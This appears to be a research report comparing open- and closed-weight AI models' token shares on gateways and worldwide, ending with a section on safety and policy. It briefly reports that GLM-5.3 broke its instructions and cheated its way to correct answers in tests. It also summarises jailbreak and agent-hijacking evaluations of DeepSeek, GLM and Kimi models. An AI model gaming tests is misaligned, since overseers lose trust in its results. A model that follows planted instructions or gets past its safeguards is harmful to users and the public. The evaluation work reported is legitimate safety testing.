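The two counts have different totals because Dirac includes all tokens from ten labs, while Tunguz includes only those from models named in the data. OpenRouter's public chart lists the ten most used models by name and groups the rest as "Others", so a count of named models can leave out many less-used ones. Suppose that, of every 100 tokens, open-weight labs have 60 and closed-weight labs have 40. If 54 of the open-weight tokens and 24 of the closed-weight tokens go to named models, the open-weight share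 of the named models' tokens is 54 out of 78, or 69%.

Dirac and Tunguz also classify models differently. Dirac sorts whole labs into open and closed, so GPT-OSS presumably counts as closed because OpenAI is mainly a closed-weight lab. Tunguz sorts model by model and would count it as open. The open-weight share was also rising quickly in June, so even a week or two between the counts could matter.

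Neither number is a share of the whole platform. If open-weight labs had 60% of the top ten labs' tokens, they had a majority of all tokens if those ten labs processed more than about 83% of the total. That seems likely, because most use goes to a few large labs, so June is a reasonable date for when open-weight labs reached a majority. In August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight.

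The change was slower when measured by requests. Mozilla reports that Google received more requests than any other lab for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August.

The "first time" in Kitson's headline is therefore true of Vercel's gateway but not of gateways in general.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

News reports about OpenRouter usually divide models by country, but a Chinese majority isn't necessarily an open-weight majority. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's main Doubao models, and some American ones are open, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Readers can easily confuse the two majorities because most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese.

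The same lab can also release both closed-weight and open-weight models. Patience reports that in October Meta released Muse Wonder as a closed-weight model and three days later published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open.

Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only partly on OpenRouter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that, among the ten most used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. More than a quarter of those tokens still went to open models from other countries. Some Chinese models are also closed. In the 2025 study, open models from all countries and closed models from outside China together accounted for about 97% of tokens, which leaves roughly 3% for closed Chinese models.

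Previews are harder to classify because a lab can offer a model through gateways before it publishes the weights, or without ever publishing them. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) lists two previews, StepFun's Step 5 and Tencent's Hy4, among the five most used models in early October. Both count as Chinese models, but they count as open-weight models only if their weights were available.

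### What the 111 trillion tokens cover

In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111.16 trillion for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones. The total a year earlier was 7.18 trillion.

The Chinese figure covers only the six Chinese models among the nine most used. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, and *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026) give the volumes of the individual models, which add up to exactly that number:

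| Model | Lab | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 65.0 |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 15.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 12.2 |
| Hy4 Flash | Tencent | 10.2 |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 4.29 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4.07 |
| Total | | 111.16 |

The American figure likewise covers three models. The remaining 79.6 trillion tokens, or 38% of the total, went to models outside the top nine, and the reports do not break those down by country. Even if American models had received all of them, the American total would have been about 99 trillion, so Chinese models were certainly ahead. The true ratio was probably less lopsided than 111 to 19.

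The six Chinese models had 53% of OpenRouter's tokens, so if all six are open-weight, open-weight models had a majority. If Hy4 Flash and M3.1 Flash are not, the other four still had 46%, and open-weight models would have reached half of all tokens with about a tenth of those outside the top nine. One of the three American models in the top nine was also open-weight, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). It was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the other two were GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5.

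Earlier weekly reports probably have the same gap, because more than a third of the tokens always belongs to neither country. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October ones from Chu, who describes OpenRouter's total as "worldwide" use of AI models.

| Week | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | American models | Neither |
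|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 53% | 9% | 38% |

Counting only the top models can also create false trends. According to the November reports, Chinese volume fell 6.67% from the week before. But DeepSeek's leading model grew 16%, GLM 5.3 Flash grew 3%, M3.1 Flash grew more than fivefold, and Hy4 Flash was new. V4.1 Flash fell 1%. Any fall in Kimi K3.1 Pro's volume would have been too small to cancel out these gains, because it had ranked below both DeepSeek models the week before. Together, the six models must have processed at least 11% more tokens than a week earlier. The reported fall probably happened because the previous week's top nine included other Chinese models that had since dropped out.

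In the following week, Chinese models on the list jumped to 165.94 trillion tokens, including 100 trillion for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese finance site. The DeepSeek model already had 31% of all OpenRouter tokens in the week to 22 November. In late 2025, no single open model had more than about a quarter of even the open-weight tokens. The open-weight majority on OpenRouter has grown, but it depends much more on one model.

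The platform also shows a gap between tokens and spending. Customers spend the most on writing code from a specification or plan, which accounts for 16.2% of all spending. 刘 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and DeepSeek's leading model 5.2%. Across all types of work, the DeepSeek model processed 16 times as many tokens as K3.1 Pro.

### Free promotions

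OpenRouter counts free and paid tokens equally in its totals. The totals accurately record what the models processed, but a promotion can make a model look more popular than it would be at its normal price.

MiniMax's M2.5 was the most used model on OpenRouter in one week of February 2026, with 2.45 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as the week before. Gülen (2026) notes in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that the coding tool Kilo Code had offered M2.5 free for a week from 12 February, and that Cline, another coding tool, ran a similar promotion.

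The 61% in Gülen's headline is also calculated from the wrong total. It is the Chinese models' share of the tokens that went to the ten most used models, 5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion. OpenRouter processed about 12.1 trillion tokens in all, so these Chinese models had 44% of the platform's tokens. Without M2.5, the Chinese share of the top ten would have been 46% instead of 61%. That comparison also removes M2.5's paying users, so the promotions must have added less than 15 points.

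Xiaomi's models benefited in the same way. On an older version of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, the free variant of Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash ranks second with 416 billion tokens, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 552 billion. In January 2026, Xiaomi had 27.2% of the open-weight tokens in Lambert and Brand's data, almost as many as DeepSeek. If all of Xiaomi's tokens had been free, excluding them would lower the Chinese share of open-weight tokens from 72.7% to about 62%.

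Dirac excludes a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2-Pro, from 18 March to 2 April because it was free then. The exclusion makes the 60–40 split in March a better guide to ordinary demand, but it doesn't affect the June figure, which could still include other free offers.

Free use does not seem to explain the majority in later months. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 6 September, free variants of MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra together had 11% of the top ten models' tokens. Only one model in the top ten, GPT-5.6 Luna, was clearly closed. Open-weight models had 83% of the top ten's tokens if Tencent's Hy4 preview is counted as open, and 63% if it is counted as closed. Without the two free variants, the figures are 81% and 59%.

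### Why Databricks' share is lower

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing company data. More than 10,000 organisations use its Unity Gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Open-weight models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% at the start of November.

Databricks treats seven model families as open-weight: GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma. The count covers only models that Databricks hosts, so it leaves out requests that the gateway passes to outside providers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The open-weight share for the whole gateway could be higher or lower.

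This is almost the opposite of Vercel's four-lab rule. Databricks runs the models itself, so its open-weight share would be zero under Vercel's rule. The difference in rules therefore cannot explain why Vercel's share is so much higher, and it probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The customers are a more likely reason. An established company may need approval from its security and legal departments before sending data to a new model, and may already have a contract with a closed-weight lab. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

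Databricks' figures are also consistent with slower change. The share of companies on its gateway that had used only one lab's models fell from 64% in July to 28% by 2 November. That fall overstates the change, because Databricks counts every lab a company has tried since 20 July, even if only once.

Databricks' customers may also have fewer very cheap options. The seven families do not include MiniMax, Tencent or Xiaomi, whose models were among the most used on OpenRouter. And a company's internal analysis or coding is less likely to resemble the consumer apps and roleplay that accounted for many open-weight tokens elsewhere.

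Quality seems a less likely obstacle, at least for coding. Le Monde Informatique reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 each completed 93.1% of tasks on tests that Databricks built from its own engineers' work. The closed-weight Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each completed 89.1%. Luna cost $0.05 per task, compared with $1.62 for Opus 5.5, so a company could save money without leaving closed-weight models.

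That may be why the growth stopped. The open-weight share on Databricks' gateway reached about 33% in September and then settled at around 31%, in a period when OpenAI cut its prices sharply. The timing does not prove that the cuts stopped the growth. But if the share can level off near a third among these customers, larger companies may not reach the open-weight majorities seen on Vercel and OpenRouter.

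All the evidence, at least between July and September, suggests a shift toward open-weight models. Their share rose more than fourfold on Databricks and roughly doubled on Vercel, and they already had a majority on OpenRouter. Fortune described the shift in August among the American businesses in Ramp's payment data as "at least a minor" one. Open-weight models gained more where developers could switch freely than where companies had established suppliers.

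### Why downloads do not measure use

Hugging Face is the main website where labs publish open-weight models, and it reports their download counts. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models there. By March 2026, these models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of those downloads and American models had 723 million. The Chinese total overtook the American one in the summer of 2025.

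Downloads cannot show whether open-weight models have a majority, because nobody can download a closed-weight model. They are also a poor measure of how much people use open-weight models. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. If a company's automated tests fetch a small model every time a programmer changes some code, the model can get thousands of downloads even if nobody uses it for anything else. A provider can also download a large model once and use that copy to answer millions of requests.

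Small models make up a much larger share of downloads than of gateway traffic. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, had 942 million downloads, or 46% of the total. But in the 2025 study of OpenRouter, Qwen models processed 5.6 trillion tokens, compared with 14.4 trillion for DeepSeek's.

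Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its size, so that small models would not dominate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target. But DeepSeek had the largest share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January, at 31.1%.

The paper argues that downloads and other measures of use are strongly correlated. This holds for the broad shift from American to Chinese open models, which appears in both sets of data at about the same time, but less well for individual labs.

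Download counts reflect some use that gateways miss. Many people run small models on their own computers, and those tokens don't pass through OpenRouter, Vercel or Databricks. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models' total use may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell, and *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, questions the apparent decline for similar reasons. The download figures show large interest in these models but don't measure how many tokens they process.

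## Do open-weight models process most of the world's AI tokens?

Open-weight models probably don't process most of the world's AI tokens, though nobody has the figures to settle it. OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway together process roughly 5% of the tokens that companies and governments report, so even a large open-weight majority there has little effect on the worldwide share. Google and ByteDance, which publish the largest company totals, mainly run closed-weight models. Open-weight models could have a worldwide majority only if they process nearly all the tokens in the parts of the market where nobody reports open and closed models separately, mainly in China and on companies' own machines.

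### Which tokens does anyone count?

Most people who use AI never use a gateway. They type into an app, or pay a monthly fee for a coding tool that sends requests straight to the lab that made it. A large company may have a contract with a lab and connect its software to the lab's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another).

| Where the tokens come from | Examples | What is public | Type of model |
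|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | ChatGPT, Gemini, Doubao | Mostly numbers of users | Mostly closed |
| Coding tools on subscription | Claude Code, Codex | No regular token totals | Mostly closed |
| Direct access to a lab's API | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek | Occasional totals from some labs | Both |
| Clouds and hosting companies | Microsoft, Fireworks, Together AI | Occasional totals, not split by model | Both |
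| Gateways | OpenRouter, Vercel, Databricks | Regular shares by model or type | Both |
| A user's own machines | Company servers, laptops, phones | Downloads | Open |

Only the gateways regularly publish figures that separate open-weight from closed-weight use. Yicai Global says OpenRouter's count leaves out nearly all the other rows, and warns that it can't be read as global market share.

### The totals that companies and governments publish

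Google discloses more about its token volume than the other large American companies do. In May, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company's products were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 105 trillion a day. Google's APIs were processing about 27 trillion a day, roughly a quarter of the total. By October, API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 46 trillion a day, more than three times the level of late 2025.

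OpenAI's latest token figure is much older. In October 2025, the company reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, or 8.6 trillion a day (OpenAI, 2025). That total excludes ChatGPT, and OpenAI has grown since. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 800 million a year earlier, but no new token total.

The only number for Microsoft is secondhand. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, puts it at over 500 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, or about 2.8 trillion a day.

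The largest totals come from China. ByteDance's Doubao models passed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), up from the 120 trillion ByteDance reported in April. In March, the head of China's National Data Administration announced a national total of 140 trillion a day, which TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) compares with roughly 100 billion in early 2024. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts the national total at over 500 trillion a day as of June.

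The table also includes two companies that specialise in running open models for others, Fireworks and Together AI. Their totals come from Constellation Research.

| Source of the tokens | Date | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| China, national total | June 2026 | over 500 |
| China, national total | March 2026 | 140 |
| ByteDance's Doubao models | June 2026 | over 180 |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | about 105 |
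| Google, APIs only | October 2026 | about 46 |
| Fireworks | August 2026 | over 40 |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 30 |
| Together AI | August 2026 | about 13 |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 8.6 |
| Microsoft (secondhand) | first half of 2025 | about 2.8 |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | July 2026 | about 1 to 3 |

Vercel says only that its gateway routes "tens of trillions" of tokens a month, so its row is a range. Google's programmers were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, probably about as many as all of Vercel's customers, or more. Pichai also says that top companies process about 1 trillion a day.

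Adding up the column would count many tokens twice. Doubao's tokens are presumably part of the Chinese total, and Google's API traffic is part of its total for all products. When an OpenRouter customer sends a request to Gemini, both OpenRouter and Google can count it. Fireworks and Together AI may also answer some requests that arrive through gateways.

Some of the totals also include video. Yang says AI-generated video is the main reason for Doubao's growth and that a single video can use tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million tokens each, six million videos a day would use 120 trillion tokens, as many as Doubao's April total. Vercel counts videos separately, so its total measures something rather different from ByteDance's.

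### Did China's token use really more than triple in three months?

The two Chinese totals are hard to reconcile because they imply that Doubao's daily tokens grew by half between the spring and June while the rest of China's grew about sixteenfold. In the spring, Doubao accounted for about 120 trillion of the country's 140 trillion daily tokens, leaving about 20 trillion for everyone else. By June, it accounted for 180 trillion of 500 trillion, leaving 320 trillion.

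Growth on that scale is possible, since agents can multiply a company's token use quickly, but a change in what officials counted seems more likely. The June figure might include companies' private systems or a wider range of apps. TechNode doesn't name the body that compiled the figure or explain the jump.

Token totals can depend heavily on what is counted. Securities Times also reports that China's public clouds handled 1,944 trillion tokens in all of 2025. At the rate reported for June 2026, the country would process that many in less than four days. Even very fast growth is unlikely to explain such a gap, so most of the national total probably comes from outside the public clouds, including ByteDance's own apps.

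### How much difference can the gateways make?

Suppose gateways carry a fraction *g* of the world's tokens. If open-weight models process a share *s* of those tokens and a share *r* of the rest, their share of the world's total is *gs* + (1 − *g*)*r*.

The published totals give a rough value for *g*. China's 500 trillion tokens a day and Google's 105 trillion hardly overlap, because Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China, so the world processed at least 605 trillion a day by the middle of 2026. OpenRouter and Vercel carried up to about 33 trillion a day in the autumn, or 5.5% of that total. Their true share is probably lower, because the 605 trillion leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and several months of growth. Counting other gateways would raise the share somewhat. If China's real total were still 140 trillion, *g* would be about 13%.

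With *g* at 5% and *s* at 60%, open-weight models on gateways process 3% of the world's tokens. To reach half, open-weight models would need at least 49.5% of the tokens outside gateways, since (0.5 − 0.03)/0.95 is 0.495. Their majority on gateways reduces the share they need elsewhere by only half a percentage point.

| Gateways' fraction of all tokens | Share needed elsewhere if gateways are 60% open | If they are 70% open | If they are 100% open |
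|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.9% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 49.5% | 48.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 48.9% | 47.8% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |

By the same formula, if *r* could be anything from zero to 100%, the open-weight share of the world's tokens could be anything from 3% to 98%. The gateway data therefore can't answer the question without evidence about *r*. Vercel's data alone narrows the range even less, because its gateway carries at most about half a percent of the world's tokens.

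### What do the other tokens run on?

The company totals give a rough estimate for mid-2026. Doubao's main models are closed-weight, and so are the Gemini models behind most of Google's AI products. Doubao and Google processed about 285 trillion tokens a day combined, while Fireworks and Together AI, which serve open-weight models, processed about 53 trillion.

(Together AI's number needs some caution. Constellation Research reports that its traffic rose from roughly 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion in nine months. That is a 13,000-fold increase, so one of the two figures may be wrong.)

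If OpenAI's API had grown as fast as Google's since October 2025, it would have been processing about 27 trillion tokens a day by July, not counting ChatGPT. Adding this estimate brings the closed-weight total to about 312 trillion a day.

That leaves the 320 trillion Chinese tokens that didn't go to Doubao. Open-weight models would need about 90% of them to reach half of the combined total. The required share should be higher, because this estimate leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic and every other closed-weight service outside China. If those services together processed more than about 61 trillion tokens a day, open-weight models would fall short of half even if they processed all 320 trillion.

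A 90% share seems too high. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are large and publish their models' weights, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. ByteDance and at least one other Chinese company also have closed models in popular apps.

Two adjustments to the estimate push in opposite directions:

- If half of Doubao's tokens are for video and video doesn't count, open-weight models need only about 76% of the other Chinese tokens. That is still a lot, but it's not out of the question.
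- If the March total for China is closer to the truth, the rest of the country had only about 20 trillion tokens a day. Open-weight models would then have at most about a fifth of the combined total, even if every one of those tokens was theirs.

The first adjustment matters because most people who read a headline about AI tokens probably think of text. In a count of text alone, open-weight models' share of the world's tokens would be closer to half than the raw totals suggest. How much closer depends on how many of the remaining Chinese tokens are also for video.

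Closed-weight models are most clearly ahead in consumer apps, at least in the United States. Rijo cites the measurement company Comscore, which compared seven AI assistants and found that ChatGPT received 50% of Americans' prompts in June 2026 and Gemini 30%. Both run closed-weight models, so open-weight models received at most 20% of the prompts. These figures count prompts rather than tokens, and one long agent task can use more tokens than hundreds of short questions. Still, for open-weight models to process most of these assistants' tokens, the smaller assistants would have to use far more tokens per prompt than ChatGPT and Gemini.

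### How much do people run on their own machines?

The estimate above leaves out open-weight models that companies and individuals run themselves, unless China's officials counted some of them. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, and most of the missing use is of open-weight models, because labs rarely let customers install closed-weight models on their own hardware.

Yang reports that Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government bodies are installing AI on private systems very quickly, helped by open licences and better support for Chinese-made chips. Public rankings of token use don't include these systems. If the jump in China's national total came from counting them for the first time, many of the extra tokens would be open-weight, and the 90% share would be more plausible.

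For smaller models there are only download counts. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reports over 900 million downloads of Google's open-weight Gemma models, which are small enough to run on local devices. Downloads are a poor guide to use, but some simple arithmetic suggests how much self-hosting could add:

| Hypothetical users | Tokens each, per day | Total, trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
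| 100 million people with a model on a laptop or phone | 10,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 companies at the level where Vercel says self-hosting starts to pay | 50 million | 5 |
| 100 very large companies | 1 trillion | 100 |

So personal devices probably don't matter much for the world total, however many people download Gemma. Self-hosting could change the answer only if a fairly large number of very heavy users do it. Pichai's figure of 1 trillion tokens a day for top companies shows users of that size exist, but he was describing work they could move from other companies' leading models to Gemini, so much of it presumably ran on closed-weight models.

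Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a hosting company can handle the chips and maintenance. If that's right, more of the open-weight growth will show up at companies like Fireworks, which do occasionally publish totals.

Closed-weight labs also have traffic that outsiders can't see, so not all of the uncounted tokens are on the open-weight side. Google's programmers used half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than 3 trillion in May, which the public knows only because Pichai mentioned it in a speech. OpenAI and Anthropic probably use their own models heavily too.

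### How gateway users differ from everyone else

People choose to use gateways, often because they want to compare prices and switch models easily, so gateway users are more likely than most AI users to end up with a cheap open-weight model. The gateways' small size wouldn't matter if their users were a fair sample of all AI users, just as a poll of a thousand randomly chosen people can describe a country of millions.

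Many companies probably buy directly from a lab and also use a gateway, which can make the gateway's figures even less representative. Suppose a company buys 90 million tokens a day directly from Anthropic and sends another 10 million through a gateway, where it tries out alternatives. If 8 million of the gateway tokens go to open-weight models, those models account for 80% of the company's usage in the gateway's records but only 8% of its total usage.

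OpenRouter data can greatly understate a company's size, as OpenAI's case shows. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* reports that OpenAI's models had only 4.9% of OpenRouter's tokens on 27 November, or 1.67 trillion. More than a year earlier, OpenAI's own API was already processing five times as many tokens a day. The company also has over a billion weekly users.

Google's 2026 figures are even stronger evidence, because its usage fell on Vercel's gateway while rising in the wider market. Between April and July, Google's tokens on the gateway fell by more than a quarter as customers switched from Gemini Flash to DeepSeek. Over roughly the same months, Google's total API traffic rose by 38%, from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute. It rose by more than 40% again in the three months to October, while the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway was passing 70%.

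Gateways probably also miss a lot of open-weight use. Fireworks says that over 95% of its traffic goes to models that customers have specialised with their own data, and a company with a custom model has little need for a gateway that offers everyone the same models. But the largest groups of users missing from the gateways are those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao.

### Are gateways an early sign of wider change?

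Unrepresentative users can still be useful for forecasting. Developers on a gateway see the same prices and new models as everyone else, but they can act on them sooner than established companies. If both groups want roughly the same things, the companies should make similar choices later.

There is some evidence for this. The open-weight share among Databricks' more cautious customers also rose quickly, though it levelled off near a third. Together AI and Fireworks probably carried more tokens between them in August than OpenRouter and Vercel combined. Developers are also building on open models, which takes more effort than changing a line of code. Constellation Research cites a count of more than 151,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen, with around 200 new ones appearing every day in the first seven months of 2026.

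Gateways are also growing faster than some alternatives. OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April, according to Yang, and nearly eight times as many in the week to 22 November. Google's API traffic only doubled between its first-quarter and third-quarter reports. If that difference lasted, gateways would carry a growing share of the world's tokens, and their data would gradually become more representative of total usage.

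This argument applies to developers, who choose their models, but not to users of consumer apps, who mostly don't. Someone who opens ChatGPT gets whatever model OpenAI decides to run, and OpenAI is unlikely to replace its own models with DeepSeek's to save money. Users can switch apps, and many did in 2026. ChatGPT's share of American prompts in Comscore's comparison fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, but more than half of what it lost went to Gemini, which is also closed-weight.

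The effect on the world total of developers switching to open-weight models depends on how many tokens come from companies' own products. At Google in May, its own products and internal use accounted for about three-quarters of tokens. If that were true everywhere, and a tenth of those tokens ran on open-weight models, open-weight models would process only about a third of the world's tokens even if developers used nothing else. Google is an extreme case because it puts AI answers into a search engine with billions of users. If companies' own products made up half of the world's tokens, and a tenth of those still ran on open-weight models, developers would have to use open-weight models for 90% of their tokens for the open-weight share to reach half of the total. An open-weight majority among developers alone is much more realistic, and the gateways are a reasonable place to look for early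 signs of it.

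## What does wide use of open-weight models change for safety and government policy?

Who runs an open-weight model matters more for safety than how many tokens it processes. A provider that hosts the model receives every request, so it can keep logs, block dangerous requests and close a customer's account. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these checks. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that companies that do so have to set up access controls, logging and monitoring themselves, but criminals won't do this.

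Once a lab releases a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the refusals that the lab trained into the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this loss of control as permanent. By contrast, a lab can withdraw a closed-weight model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June.

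Gateways send requests to hosted models, so the 56% in August does not measure unsupervised use.

Hosting a model makes supervision possible but doesn't guarantee it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism from DeepSeek V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every request they made openly. When they used three fairly simple methods to get around its safeguards, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One of the methods had circulated publicly for the previous model and still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have blocked it on its own servers, but evidently hadn't.

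### Where do the data go?

When a Chinese lab serves its own model, the customer's text goes to that lab. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, so officials could demand any records the lab keeps, perhaps even if its servers are abroad. When an American company hosts the same weights, the text goes to that company and American law applies. The lab receives nothing, because the weights are only numbers and do not send data to it.

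| Who runs the model | Who receives the text | Who can cut the user off | In Vercel's open-weight share? | In Databricks' open-weight share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese lab | The lab | The lab | Yes | No |
| An American host | The host | The host | No | Only if Databricks is the host |
| The customer | Nobody else | Nobody | No | No |

(A gateway in between also handles the text and can refuse to pass it on.)

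If Vercel still used its four-lab rule in September, all of the 56% went to companies based in China, while none of Databricks' 30.9% did. Vercel's lower-profile customers may care less about where a lab is based than Databricks' established companies do, or may send the Chinese labs only harmless material. A European company that wants its data under its own country's law would need to use a local host or run the model on its own machines, since an American host is foreign too.

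Switching to an American host does not change how the model behaves unless the host adds its own filters or trains the model further. Without those changes, a model that is easy to trick or repeats propaganda will have the same problems on a server in Virginia.

### How do the models do in safety tests?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports large differences:

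- DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8%.
- Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey an attacker's malicious instructions instead of doing the user's task. In a simulation, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.
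- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

One of the four American models was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, so this was not a clean comparison of open with closed models. The differences may have more to do with how much work each lab put into safety than with whether its models are open. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the government had a view about the result. But the jailbreak finding is in line with what Struppek and colleagues found on a newer DeepSeek model eight months later.

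Political bias probably has little effect on code or a message about a late parcel, but it could have more effect in personal assistants, where use of DeepSeek grew a lot in July.

A later test had more mixed results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried hijacked the model. Against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A Chinese lab can evidently make an open-weight model fairly hard to hijack.

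GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were weaker. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on the potential for misuse, because the testers only varied their prompts and did not try to remove the model's refusals.

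### How capable are they at hacking?

Safeguards matter less if a model can't do much harm. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

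The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer would run into those safeguards, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So for someone with bad intentions, the practical gap between K3 and the closed models was smaller than the gap in scores.

In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next, more capable model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay does not seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques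 never worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and loses business to cheap open-weight models, but outside evidence supports at least their claims about GLM-5.3's abilities. They cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security company Irregular also saw it succeed at multistage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in separate tests, which should also worry honest customers.

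### Washington considers a ban

American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models well before K3. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025, but other officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

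K3's release in July revived the idea. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration still supported both distillation and open weights in principle, and objected only to distillation done secretly and on a large scale. In September, three US security agencies made the same accusation against six Chinese companies, including all four labs in Vercel's count (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

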